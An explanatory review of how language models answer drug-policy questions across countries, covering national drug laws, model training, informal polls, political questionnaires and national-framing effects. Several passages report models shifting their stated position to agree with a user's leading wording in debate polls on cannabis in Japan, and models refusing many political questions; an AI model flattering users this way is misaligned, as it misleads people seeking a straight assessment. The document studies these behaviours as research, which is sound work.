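# How language models answer drug-policy questions across countries, and what causes the differences

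## Drug policy, national differences and how a model comes to an answer

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write replies. People use these models through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini, and some ask whether drugs should be legal. Governments and voters disagree about that, and a model's reply can vary with the country of the company that built the model, the language of the question, and the country the question mentions. Researchers have mostly learned of these differences from a few drug questions in wider studies of political opinion in language models. Understanding that work requires a little knowledge of drug law and of how developers build a model.

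Many young people already ask chatbots about drugs. Triguero Roura and Mauro (2026), in *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults*, surveyed 995 US residents aged 18 to 29, and 321 of them (32.3%) had asked generative AI about substances. More of the sample (57.5%) had searched Google for this information, including nearly all the chatbot users, which suggests that chatbots add to search more than they replace it. About half of the 321 asked at least once a month. Most (92.8%) asked about the consequences of use, such as risks. Nearly half asked for facts about a substance, such as dosage, and about a third asked about addiction and related topics. They trusted the answers about substances slightly more than those for general use (3.66 versus 3.51 on a five-point scale), but found them less helpful.

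The respondents came from a paid online panel, which may overstate use among young Americans as a whole. None of the categories in the results covers law or policy, so the survey gives no figure for people who ask whether a drug should be legal. But a reply about risk can easily include a claim about the law, and someone who relies on a claim that is true in one country can be arrested in another. *About the Penalties for Drug Offenses in Japan*, a leaflet for foreigners from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, warns that some cannabis products sold legally abroad are illegal to bring into Japan. Importing cannabis there carries one to ten years in prison.

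### Legalisation, decriminalisation and harm reduction

Legalisation makes the production, sale and use of a drug lawful, usually under regulation. Decriminalisation removes criminal penalties for possession or use while supply stays illegal. Mohebbian, Najafi and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Exploring the impact of drug decriminalization and legalization policies on mental health*, and add that governments which decriminalise typically replace criminal penalties with administrative fines or referral to treatment. They also distinguish commercialisation from legalisation. A state can run a legal market itself, as Uruguay does with its closely controlled cannabis market, or it can let private firms produce, advertise and sell the drug.

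Harm reduction is a different kind of policy that aims to lessen the damage of drug use without requiring people to stop, for instance by providing clean syringes, drug checking, or rooms where staff supervise people as they inject. A government can pay for all of these and still prosecute possession. According to the Scottish Government's *International approaches to drug law reform*, Vancouver opened North America's first supervised consumption site in 2003 under an exemption from Canada's drug laws, long before any Canadian government decriminalised any drug.

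Someone may reasonably support one of these policies and reject another. The task force that advised Canada's government on cannabis in 2016 objected to decriminalisation because it leaves production and sale to criminal organisations and leaves users with an untested product. The task force saw this as a reason to go further and legalise. An opponent of legal sale might prefer decriminalisation because it doesn't create a legal market. So a model that answers "no" to "Should drugs be legal?" might still answer either way when asked whether people should be arrested for possession. The question also doesn't specify which drug, and a person's view of cannabis is a poor guide to their view of heroin.

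### How far national laws differ

Canada legalised cannabis in 2018 but prohibits most other drugs. It removed cannabis from the Controlled Drugs and Substances Act, the main federal drug law, and set up a regulated market. Adults may carry up to 30 grams. The national minimum age is 18, and provinces may set a higher one.

British Columbia went further for three years. *The decriminalization of illicit drugs in British Columbia* (Russell, Ali and colleagues, 2024) describes a federal exemption that let adults in the province possess up to 2.5 grams of certain drugs, including opioids, cocaine, methamphetamine and MDMA. The exemption began on January 31, 2023 and expired on January 31, 2026. The province did not ask to extend it, and its health minister, Josie Osborne, said the pilot "hasn't delivered the results" officials had hoped for, according to WTOP's *British Columbia ending its 3-year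 drug decriminalization pilot project* (2026).

Both sides can cite the pilot's record. Police logged an average of 509 possession offences a month in the year before it and 165 a month under its original terms, according to the BC Centre for Disease Control's *Decriminalization in B.C.* The average rose to 403 in the year after revised terms took effect in May 2024. Researchers found no statistically significant change in the rate of deaths from unregulated drugs during the first 11 months. Supervised consumption, drug checking and the supply of clean equipment continue, because they have separate legal permissions.

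Portugal decriminalised personal possession of every illegal drug in 2001. Police there send people they find with drugs to a commission, which judges whether their drug use is frequent and problematic. JURIST's *British Columbia’s failed drug decriminalization pilot program leaves toxic crisis unresolved* explains that the commission presumes most people are infrequent users, suspends their cases, and drops them after six months if police do not refer them again. The commission directs frequent users to treatment, and they face administrative sanctions if they refuse. British Columbia built nothing equivalent, so "decriminalisation" refers to rather different systems in the two places. Portugal's early results were good, with more people in treatment and less transmission of HIV. Russell and colleagues note that some of those trends have since reversed, and that overdoses and waiting times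 for treatment have risen.

Japan has moved the other way. On December 12, 2024, it made cannabis use itself a crime and raised the maximum sentence for possession from five years to seven, as Jiji Press's *Japan Implements Revised Laws to Criminalize Cannabis Use* reported. The same revision allowed cannabis-derived medicines, provided their safety and efficacy are confirmed. Courts hear cases over very small amounts, such as the 0.831 grams in Japan Today's *1-yr imprisonment sought for ex-Japan volleyball player over cannabis*.

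China is harder to classify. The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国禁毒法* (2007), the country's Anti-Drug Law, lists cannabis alongside heroin and cocaine and bans growing, making, selling and using all of them. Yet China treats drug use as an administrative violation, a class of offence below crime, as Sixth Tone's *Revised Law Sparks Debate in China Over Petty Offense Privacy* explains. Police can still impose fines and detention for these offences without any court, under a law whose latest revision the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *This Week in Asian Law* summarises. Officials counted about 134,000 cases of drug use in 2025, according to 朱 and 魏 (2026), in *国家禁毒办:新发现35岁以下青少年吸毒人数同比下降41.6%*. If decriminalisation simply means having no criminal penalties for use, China belongs near Portugal, a comparison few people in either country would recognise. A model that tells a user "drug use is not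 a crime in China" would be technically right but would badly mislead the user about the penalties.

The outcomes of these laws do not show which is best. Mohebbian and colleagues point out that France and Sweden prohibit drugs and have seen persistent or rising use, while Japan has heavy penalties and reports low use. They conclude that a policy's effects depend on the country's health system, police and public attitudes. A model therefore learns from text in which supporters of each policy can cite countries as evidence.

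Public opinion also varies, and it can differ from the law. In 2020, Oregon's voters chose to decriminalise possession of hard drugs, making it the first US state to do so. Critics later called the policy a failure, pointing to public drug use, and the state repealed it from September 2024. In China, a much smaller change set off a fierce online argument when people learned that the state would seal the records of petty offences, including drug use, from January 2026. These episodes don't measure opinion as a poll would, but they suggest that the two debates had very different starting points, since Oregonians were arguing over whether possession should be a crime at all, while Chinese internet users were arguing over whether offenders' records should be sealed.

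Several of these rules changed between late 2024 and early 2026. Answers from a model trained on older text may still describe British Columbia as tolerating possession of small amounts of drugs, or Japan as punishing possession of cannabis but not its use. Being out of date is a different fault from taking a side, so a study of national differences has to measure whether answers get the law right separately from their stance, meaning the position an answer takes on a policy (for, against or neutral).

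### From training text to an answer

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage can move its stance on drugs.

Pretraining comes first. The developer collects an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token which really did come next receives a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training lowers this quantity, known as the loss:

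L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

Each term is larger when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. The formula doesn't measure truth or a fair balance between countries. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of the passages in the training text that begin "Cannabis should be" continue with "legal". A model that fits this text well will give "legal" a probability of about 70% after those words. The probability also depends on the surrounding text, so the same words at the end of a Japanese police notice could have a very different continuation.

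The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about cannabis, it may produce an answer or a list of further questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. The developer trains it further on examples of good replies. Often human raters, or another model, also compare pairs of replies, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Some developers write down principles and train the model to follow them. At this stage, a model can learn to set out both sides of a contested question, add a health warning or decline to give an opinion, all of which can affect its answers on drug policy. If raters consistently prefer a neutral reply on legalisation, the model will tend to give one, whatever the balance of opinion in its pretraining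 text.

A model's answer also depends on the product built around it. A company usually places its own instructions ahead of the user's question, and these can set the tone, give the date, or bar certain subjects. Separate filters may check the question or the reply and block either. Some products also run a web search, which can correct an outdated account of the law. Fewer of these additions apply in the programming interface that many researchers use, so a model's answers there are only a rough guide to its answers in a chat app, and vice versa.

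The same question can also get different answers on different tries, because the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose a model answers "yes" to legal cannabis 60% of the time in English and 45% of the time in Japanese. If a researcher asks once in each language, the two answers will match 49% of the time. They will be "yes" in English and "no" in Japanese 33% of the time, and the reverse 18% of the time. A single pair of chatbot screenshots is therefore weak evidence of a national difference, and careful researchers repeat each question many times.

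### Four meanings of "national difference"

A report that a model "answers differently by country" can describe any of four comparisons. One question about cannabis is enough to separate them.

| What changes | How the question looks |
|---|---|
| Developer country | "Should cannabis be legal?", in English, to a model from an American company and then to a model from a Chinese company |
| Prompt language | "Should cannabis be legal?" and then "大麻は合法であるべきですか。", to the same model |
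| Named country | "Should cannabis be legal in Canada?" and then "Should cannabis be legal in Japan?", to the same model |
| Nationality prompt | "Answer as a citizen of Canada. Should cannabis be legal?" and then "Answer as a citizen of Japan. Should cannabis be legal?", to the same model |

Developer country is the country where the company or institute that made the model is based. Comparing models by developer country means comparing whole products. The American and Chinese models differ in training text, raters, size and release date, and any of these might explain a gap between their answers. The other three comparisons, which we can call national framing, keep the model fixed and change only the prompt.

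When an experiment varies the prompt language, the request should mean the same thing in both versions, so the translator must keep legalisation and decriminalisation distinct. Even if the translation is faithful, the Japanese sentence does not say which country it is about. A model may take it as a question about Japan, much as a Japanese reader would, and the experimenter will then have unintentionally changed the country as well as the language.

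Naming a country changes which facts are relevant. Canada already has licensed cannabis shops and experience with them, while allowing legal sale in Japan would mean undoing a law that parliament recently tightened. A model could apply the same standard to both countries and still support legal cannabis in Canada but advise caution in Japan, because the effects of a drug law depend heavily on the country. A difference between the two answers is therefore not enough to show bias. To judge that, one would have to check whether the model gives reasons that fit each country or just repeats the local law.

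When a model is prompted to answer as a Canadian or a Japanese person, the reply is best read as its estimate of what such a person would say, which can be checked against polls in that country. The reply reveals little about the position the model takes when nobody assigns it a role. Accuracy is also hard to define, because citizens of the same country disagree. A model that gave the majority view every time it played a Japanese citizen would get the majority right but misrepresent the country by leaving out everyone else's views.

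### Three candidate causes

Researchers who find a difference of any of these kinds usually reach for one of three explanations.

Training data is the simplest cause of these differences. Countries and languages supply unequal amounts of text, with different slants. Research on drug laws illustrates how lopsided a body of writing can be. Mohebbian and colleagues looked for studies of how liberal drug laws affect mental health and found 55 that qualified, including 29 from the United States and 18 from Canada. All 55 were about cannabis. They searched only for work in English, which must explain part of the imbalance. But a model trained mainly on English text would have learned from a similar selection, and might answer a general question about drug laws as though it were about cannabis in North America.

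Developer choices are a company's decisions about which text to keep or discard, which replies to reward, what instructions to place before the user's question, and what to block. Some follow from the company's published rules or from national law. Others are not about drugs but still affect answers about them. A general policy of staying neutral on political questions will also make a model's answers on cannabis more neutral, and a cautious approach to medical advice may affect its answers about harm reduction.

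The remaining candidate is the cultural prior, a model's learned expectation of what people in a country or language community think. If training has linked the Japanese language to disapproval of drugs, the model may lean towards a disapproving answer when asked about cannabis in Japanese, even if the user has expressed no view and the question is about Canada. The expectation may match real opinion in Japan, or it may be a stereotype learned from foreign writing about Japan. A nationality prompt explicitly calls for such an expectation, but it can also shape the answer unrequested when only the language changes.

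These explanations overlap. A model learns cultural priors from data, so showing that it relies on one does not rule out training data as the origin. Developers choose the data, and in post-training they can strengthen or suppress a prior. For example, a Chinese company's model might oppose legal cannabis when someone asks in Chinese. It may have been trained mostly on Chinese text that opposes it. Its developer may have rewarded answers in line with Chinese law. Or the model may associate the language with users who expect opposition. All three could influence the same answer, so researchers can seldom identify the cause of a difference between two answers from the difference alone.

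## What models say when questionnaires and polls ask about drugs

We need to establish that models from different countries answer drug questions differently before we can explain why, and few of their answers have been published. The most direct ones come from three informal polls, with 27 answers in total. Researchers have also given language models several large political questionnaires, at least two of which include a question about drugs, but they usually publish totals across many subjects and leave out the answers to individual questions.

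### Three small polls

The largest of the three is *Globally, marijuana should be*, a 2026 poll by Opper, a company that sells software for building with AI models. In the poll's single question, several models completed the title by choosing "recreationally legal", "medically legal", "decriminalized" or "illegal", and gave their reasons. Researchers call this format, in which each model picks from a short list of answers, forced choice.

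Fifteen models voted. Eight chose recreational legality, four decriminalisation, three medical legality, and none prohibition. Sorting them by developer country gives this:

| Developer country | Recreationally legal | Decriminalised | Medically legal | Illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| China | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rows for American and Chinese models are almost the same. The Chinese models' answers did not match Chinese law, which bans cannabis. Their reasons drew heavily on the Americas, and none of the seven mentioned China. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote about mass incarceration and racial disparities in law enforcement, and MiniMax M2.5 pointed to Canada, Uruguay, Colorado and California.

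The table is weak evidence. Each model answered once, and a second run might have changed some votes. The models also aren't independent, since DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Perplexity's Sonar each account for two of them. Both Sonar models searched the web before answering and chose medical legality, partly because they found that more than 44 countries allow it. Their votes may reflect the search results more than the models' training. France has only one vote, from Mistral's Magistral Small.

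The samples are also too small to reveal even a large gap. Suppose four of the seven American models had chosen recreational legality and none of the seven Chinese models had. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

The options are also a problem, because medical legality and decriminalisation aren't steps on one scale. A country can have either without the other. Japan, for example, allows cannabis-derived medicines but prosecutes people for using cannabis. Magistral Small's stated reasons for choosing decriminalisation included that it allows medical use where necessary, so its position may have differed very little from that of the models that voted for medical legality.

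The other two polls had six models each. In Opper's *Should all drugs be legalized*, Claude Opus 4.6 voted yes and the other five voted no, including Kimi K2.5, the only Chinese model. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro voted no but recommended decriminalising possession, and Gemini also recommended legalising the less harmful drugs.

Opper asked six models, four American and two Chinese, "Should drug possession be legalized?" The options were "yes", "no", "depends on the implemented policy" and "other". All six chose "depends".

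Seven models appear in more than one of the polls, so their answers can be compared. A dash means the poll did not include the model.

| Model | Developer country | Cannabis worldwide | Drug possession | All drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | United States | Recreationally legal | – | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | Recreationally legal | Depends | No |
| Sonar Pro | United States | Medically legal | – | No |
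| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | – | Depends | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | Recreationally legal | – | No |
| MiniMax M2.5 | China | Recreationally legal | Depends | – |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | China | Medically legal | Depends | – |

The answers differ far more between questions than between countries. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 both answered in favour of legal cannabis and against legalising all drugs. Someone who asked one model about cannabis and the other about all drugs would find a sharp national difference that came entirely from the wording.

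### Drug questions inside larger questionnaires

The Political Compass is an online test of 62 propositions that places people on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian). One proposition is that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a criminal offence. This describes decriminalisation, so a model could agree with it and still oppose legal sale. Researchers who give models the test usually publish the final coordinates. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites an audit in which 96.3% of models landed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart. A model in that quarter probably agrees with the marijuana proposition, but it could reject it and still land there, because one answer among 62 hardly moves the coordinates.

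The EU and I questionnaire, written to help voters choose a party before the 2019 European elections, has 22 statements, including "The legalisation of the personal use of soft drugs is to be welcomed". In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) put all 22 to the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. With its standard instructions, which were to keep its responses "socially unbiased", the model did not give an opinion on any of the statements. It answered only after the researchers replaced those instructions with others such as "Always answer."

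Even then, the published results are scores on seven themes, and nobody could work out a model's answer about soft drugs from them. Agreeing with the drugs statement raises a model's score for "liberal society" and lowers its score for "law and order". But six other statements also affect the liberal-society score, on matters that include same-sex marriage, euthanasia, asylum and the punishment of criminals. Agreeing about soft drugs also moves the model towards the "pro-EU" end of a separate chart of attitudes to the European Union.

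Given only a party's name, the model correctly predicted the positions of German, French and Greek parties on the liberal-society statements about 74% of the time, so its failure to answer was not due to ignorance of European politics.

The largest recent trial of this kind of questionnaire used Smartvote, which is Swiss. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Barmettler gave 67 of its 75 questions to 72 models and analysed the 66 models that answered enough questions. The models came from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel. The developer's country did not predict a model's position in the Swiss political space (p = 0.872, meaning that shuffling the country labels at random would usually produce differences at least as large). All the questions were in German, so the result might not hold in Chinese or English.

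The paper does not report answers to individual questions or mention drugs. Barmettler has released the data, so anyone could check whether the 67 questions include one about cannabis and, if so, count the answers by the country of each model's developer.

The ValueConsistency dataset is poorly suited to comparing drug-policy answers across countries, because a comparison needs the same question about each country and the dataset's topic lists differ by design. To build it, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, had GPT-4 propose topics that are controversial in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. After checking, they kept between 21 and 28 per country. Their printed examples include abortion and gun control for the United States, the college entrance exam and Taiwan for China, refugee policy for Germany, and nuclear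 power plants for Japan. None of the printed examples is about drugs, though the full lists might include a drug topic.

Without item-level answers, the left and libertarian lean of most models is uncertain evidence that they favour liberal drug laws. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because their strong positions on different topics cancelled out. A single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another.

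This kind of guess is especially risky for drug policy, which involves both personal freedom and law and order. Barmettler cites an earlier study in which models, now out of date, leaned left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order. In the Smartvote data, models were significantly to the left of parliament in nine of 13 policy categories. The exceptions were democracy and media, foreign policy, security, and ethics, and a cannabis question would fit fairly well under security or ethics.

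### Listed options, refusals and rewording

The poll on possession shows how much a "depends" option can affect results, since no model voted yes or no when it was available. The models' reasons were less evenly balanced than their votes. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, wrote that criminalising possession alone is "ineffective and counterproductive". A coder would record its stance as neutral from the vote alone, but probably as support for decriminalisation after reading the whole reply.

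When models are forced to choose an option, their reasoning can also contradict their choice. Chalkidis and Brandl fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 on speeches by members of five party groups in the European Parliament, then gave each version the EU and I statements. The versions often picked one option and argued for another, sometimes choosing "completely agree" and then explaining why the statement was wrong. The researchers had to read and code the explanations by hand. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, but a study that records only the chosen letter would miss it.

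Many models sometimes decline to answer, and the same model can refuse one set of political questions and answer another freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 83.6% of the Smartvote questions. Barmettler also asked models to vote on Swiss referendums. Gemini refused 98% of the time when given a short summary in German, but 13% when given the full official booklet with the arguments for and against. It answered every time in Opper's three drug polls, and one of its answers was that cannabis should be legal for recreational use everywhere. So its refusals in the Swiss tests don't show that it avoids drug policy, or politics in general.

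Researchers then have to decide how to score refusals. Barmettler excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the Smartvote questions, and scored the other models' missing answers as the midpoint between yes and no. The main test gave the same result when repeated with other values. The choice could matter much more when comparing countries on a single drug question. If, for example, Chinese models refused to discuss cannabis half the time and otherwise opposed legalising it, they would appear mildly opposed under midpoint scoring but firmly opposed if the refusals were left out.

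Studies disagree about how much wording affects models' answers. Some researchers have found that small changes to the prompt substantially change a model's Political Compass result. Moore and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier and found that large ones gave fairly consistent answers to rephrased questions, about as consistent as those of the people they surveyed. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since much of the earlier work used smaller models.

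Moore and colleagues also found that a model's consistency across different questions about the same topic depended on the topic. They scored inconsistency on a scale that starts at 0, for identical answers, and reaches about 0.46 when a model's answers reverse completely. The chat version of Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. The euthanasia questions included whether it should be legal and whether people could misuse it if it were. One can reasonably answer yes to both, but the first answer counts as support for euthanasia and the second as opposition. The same can happen with drugs. A model may answer that adults should be able to buy cannabis and also that legal shops would make it easier for teenagers to get, so its measured stance will depend on which of these questions the questionnaire includes.

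### When the model writes freely

People who ask a chatbot about cannabis rarely give it four options to choose from. They ask an open question and get several paragraphs, which may never state a position. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) studied such replies by asking eight models "Should we legalize cannabis?" and questions on 27 other contested topics. Five of the models were American and three were Chinese. All except GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, were fairly recent at the time of the test, in July and August 2026.

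Each model answered every question 30 times, five times at each of six length settings. That makes 240 answers about cannabis, by far the largest collection described here. No model refused to answer about cannabis, although two declined some questions about prostitution or choosing a baby's sex.

The researchers compared each answer with a list of arguments written by a professional debater. For cannabis, the list has six arguments in favour and five against. The arguments in favour include the claims that alcohol and tobacco do more harm yet remain legal, that the state could regulate a legal product, and that people may do as they like with their own bodies. The arguments against include addiction, accidents, and the risk that children will get hold of the drug. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked each argument as asserted, raised only to be dismissed, or absent. Its marks agreed with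 those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

The researchers used this to work out how much space each side got, which side came first, and which arguments the model kept when it had only 50 words. An answer can mention both sides and still lean heavily toward one. For example, it might devote four sentences to regulation and tax revenue, then add "Some worry about addiction, but alcohol is worse." Someone counting only stated opinions would classify this answer as neutral because it contains no statement that cannabis should be legal.

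All eight models leaned libertarian on social questions by each of the three main measures. On average, 62.5% of their answers opened with a libertarian argument. Answers that opened with an authoritarian argument dismissed it 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for those that opened with a libertarian one. These figures pool all the social topics, so they don't show whether the cannabis answers leaned either way, or how far. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan have released the answers and the marks, which a researcher could use to calculate the cannabis result separately for American and Chinese models.

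The models also differed in how openly they took a position. Across all topics, the share of words that stated a conclusion or recommendation ranged from 10.2% for Grok 4 to 23.0% for Qwen3.7-Plus. Researchers looking for explicit stances will find more in Qwen's answers than in Grok's, even if the two models arrange their arguments similarly.

### From a principle to a bill

A model that answers "yes" to "Should drugs be legal?" may still reject a specific legalization bill, which is the kind of choice governments face. Barmettler's main experiment tested for this gap in politics generally by comparing the Smartvote answers with votes on real proposals.

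For Smartvote, 184 elected members of the Swiss parliament had answered the same questions as the models. The answers "no", "rather no", "rather yes" and "yes" count as 0, 25, 75 and 100, and agreement between a model and a party is

Agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − party's answer)² / 100²)

On a single question where the party answers "yes", a model that answers "rather yes" scores 100 × (1 − 25²/100²), or about 94, and a model that answers "no" scores 0.

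The second test used 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main version, models read the government's short German summary of each proposal and replied "Ja" or "Nein". Agreement with a party was the share of referendums on which the model's answer matched the party's official recommendation. Nine leading models took part, but Gemini was dropped because of its refusals, leaving eight.

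On Smartvote, the eight models agreed most with left-wing parties and tended to agree less with parties further right, with an average correlation of −0.77 between a party's left-right position and its agreement with a model. On the referendums, that correlation averaged +0.34. From Smartvote to the referendums, agreement fell by 37 percentage points with the Social Democrats and 33 with the Greens, but only 6 with the centre-right FDP. On the referendums, five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

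Barmettler favors the explanation that models approve of progressive aims but become more cautious when a proposal has definite drawbacks. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties do, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree with those parties less, even if it has not moved to the right. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large fit this explanation very well. Grok voted yes on three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The other six models voted yes about half the time, so a general dislike of change explains their shift less well.

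The shift is clear, but its cause is uncertain. Another possible explanation is that the models remember the referendum results from training. GPT-5.4 matched the result in 97.9% of the referendums. Barmettler argues that remembering results would not decide which party a model agrees with. But a model that repeated the results would agree most with the parties that usually win, and in Switzerland those tend to be near the centre. Cohere's Command A matched the public on 80% of votes held before its release and 75% of those held after, which suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation. However, there were only eight later votes, and the two tests covered different proposals and used different answer scales.

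Barmettler names no drug vote among the 48, so any application to drugs is an inference. A hypothetical bill might let adults buy 30 grams of cannabis a month from licensed shops, fund treatment with a 20% tax, and bar towns from refusing a shop. A model that supports legal cannabis could vote no because of the last provision. On a yes-or-no ballot, that vote would look the same as one from a model that supports a ban.

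The general question obscures this because the model has to supply the details. In Opper's cannabis poll, Claude Opus 4 supported legal sale with age limits, quality controls and laws against impaired driving, none of which the question had mentioned. In the poll on all drugs, Kimi K2.5 assumed unrestricted access to carfentanil, an extremely potent opioid, and voted no. These polls therefore partly measure which policy a model assumes. Asking about a specific bill is a fairer test of whether two models disagree, because both are answering about the same policy.

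Asking a model to vote on a bill also brings in the existing law, which can create a false national difference. A model that votes no on almost everything, as Grok 4.20 did in the Swiss test, would reject both a bill to open cannabis shops in Japan and a bill to close them in Canada. Those votes would keep cannabis illegal in Japan and legal in Canada. A researcher might conclude that the model has absorbed Japanese disapproval and Canadian tolerance, even though it simply rejected a change in the law both times.

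Asking the model about bills to loosen and bills to tighten drug laws in each country would show whether it resists change or favours stricter laws. If it rejects both legalisation and harsher penalties in Japan, it is probably resisting change, but if it rejects legalisation and accepts harsher penalties, it favours stricter laws.

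## What changes when the question names a country, a nationality or another language

When Opper asked what the legal status of marijuana should be "globally", GPT-5.4 chose recreational legality. When a user of the same polling tool argued against legal cannabis in Japan, GPT-5.4 agreed with the user. The two answers conflict if we read "globally" literally, though the first may not have taken Japan into account.

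Experiments that keep the model fixed and change only the national framing can show how common such shifts are and whether they bring answers closer to what people in a country think. Only the evidence on named countries deals directly with drugs, and it consists of informal polls about Japan and a Swedish study of drug harm. The experiments on nationality and language are much larger, but they cover politics and values in general, so their results may not apply to drug policy.

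### Cannabis in Japan

The polls come from Opper's *AI Roundtable*, a free tool in which anyone can type a question, define the possible answers and choose the models. The models first answer independently. The user can then add a debate round, in which each model receives the others' reasons and may change its answer.

Two neutrally worded questions gave opposite results. All five models voted yes on Opper's *Should weed be legalised for recreational use?*, which names no country, but all six voted "NG", Japanese shorthand for "no good", on Opper's *What are your thoughts on the legalization of cannabis in Japan?* The real contrast is probably less sharp, because the polls used different sets of models, only the first specified recreational use, and a debate round can turn a majority into unanimity. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently argued for legal cannabis in Japan before changing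 their votes, since Perplexity's Sonar Pro rejected "pro-legalization arguments" from both in its final reply.

GPT-5.4 responded to much the same argument with and without a reference to Japan, which allows a closer comparison. One Opper debate concerned the claim that cannabis should be legal because it is less addictive than alcohol or tobacco. All four models agreed with the claim, and GPT-5.4 called it "persuasive as one factor". In an Opper debate about Japan, GPT-5.4 dismissed the comparison with alcohol and tobacco as "not a sufficient justification" for legal recreational cannabis. The votes point in opposite directions, but the two opinions are compatible, because an argument can support a policy without being enough to justify it.

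The debate about Japan also included a leading question. The user described a legal scholar who defends cannabis on the grounds that alcohol and tobacco are legal, then objected that the scholar ignores police officers, nurses and addiction groups. The user saw no benefit in having more addictive substances. Three of the four models agreed with the user, and Grok 4.20 disagreed.

Opper has another version in which the user complains that Grok "seems determined to push for cannabis legalization" and asks whether each model would join Grok's "ruling party" or the opposition. All six chose the opposition, including Grok, which now argued that legal cannabis would do Japan more harm than good. The country and the policy were the same in both debates, so only the wording or chance can explain Grok's reversal.

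Other users, or the same one, submitted versions that added more pressure. One asks how far an AI would be responsible if Japanese cannabis advocates relied on its statements and ruined their careers. In Opper's debate on that version, five of six models voted "disagree". When Opper ran very similar text without a debate round, only three of six did. "Disagree" could mean disagreeing with legalisation or with the user.

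Naming Japan probably makes these models more cautious, because their answers to the neutral question also opposed legal cannabis. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2.5 all supported legal recreational sale in the worldwide poll and opposed it in the "ruling party" debate. But a model that tends to agree with its user would have done the same for any country. Measuring the effect of the country would require putting the same neutral sentence to these models about Japan, about Canada and with no country named, many times each and without a debate.

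Some of the models' reasons concern conditions that a researcher could check. Gemini argued that legal markets elsewhere replaced a large illegal trade, and that Japan has no such trade. Claude Opus 4 pointed out that the countries that legalised cannabis already had many users. Other reasons appeal to national character. Grok cited Japan's "social harmony", and Gemini described a society that "does not culturally demand" cannabis. A model could give reasons like these from assumptions about a culture, without any evidence about the effects of a law.

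A researcher could separate the effect of a country's conditions from the effect of its name by describing a country with Japan's laws and low drug use without naming it. If a model's answers still opposed legal cannabis, they would be based on those conditions. If they opposed it only when the question named Japan, they would be based on what the model associates with the name.

### Drug harm in Sweden and in the world

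For *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, Näslund, Ott and colleagues (2026) surveyed 110 students at Umeå University in autumn 2023. They also pasted the same Swedish questionnaire into GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest public model, and collected 40 sets of answers. In one part, the students and GPT-4 ranked seven classes of drug (alcohol, benzodiazepines, cannabis, injectable opioids, prescription opioids, psychedelics and stimulants) by harm to society, first in Sweden and then in the world. The study measured opinions about harm, not about policy.

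The students and GPT-4 produced identical rankings for the world. For Sweden, the students placed both classes of opioid higher than GPT-4 did, and stimulants and benzodiazepines lower. Since their world rankings matched, naming the country changed at least one of the rankings, but the comparison alone doesn't show which.

It doesn't show who was right about Sweden either. Medical students see Swedish patients, but these students rated their own knowledge of drug harm at only 5.8 out of 10. GPT-4 rated its own at 8.3, but a higher self-rating isn't evidence of greater knowledge. Näslund and colleagues suggest that language models draw on information from around the world and may miss what local clinicians notice. That would fit the results. When GPT-4 rated 28 substances by harm to the user, its ratings resembled those of expert panels in Britain, the European Union, Australia and New Zealand,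 whose published work it may have learned from. The panels weren't fully independent, since one senior researcher took part in all of them.

A harm ranking is a poor guide to a stance on drug law. In both settings, the students and GPT-4 ranked alcohol as the most harmful drug class and cannabis as the second least harmful, yet alcohol is legal in Sweden and cannabis is not. The definition of harm to society also included how many people use a drug, so someone could rank cannabis as less harmful because a ban limits its use, and support the ban for the same reason.

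The 40 sets of answers also provide much less evidence than 40 separate trials would, because the researchers collected them in five conversations. Within each conversation, GPT-4 had access to its earlier answers and may have repeated them. The model is also now three years out of date.

### Answering as a citizen of a country

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset for comparing a model's answers with public opinion in different countries. Its 2,556 multiple-choice questions come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. The researchers tested one model from their employer, Anthropic. The model was pretrained mostly on English text, and most of the people who rated its replies were North American.

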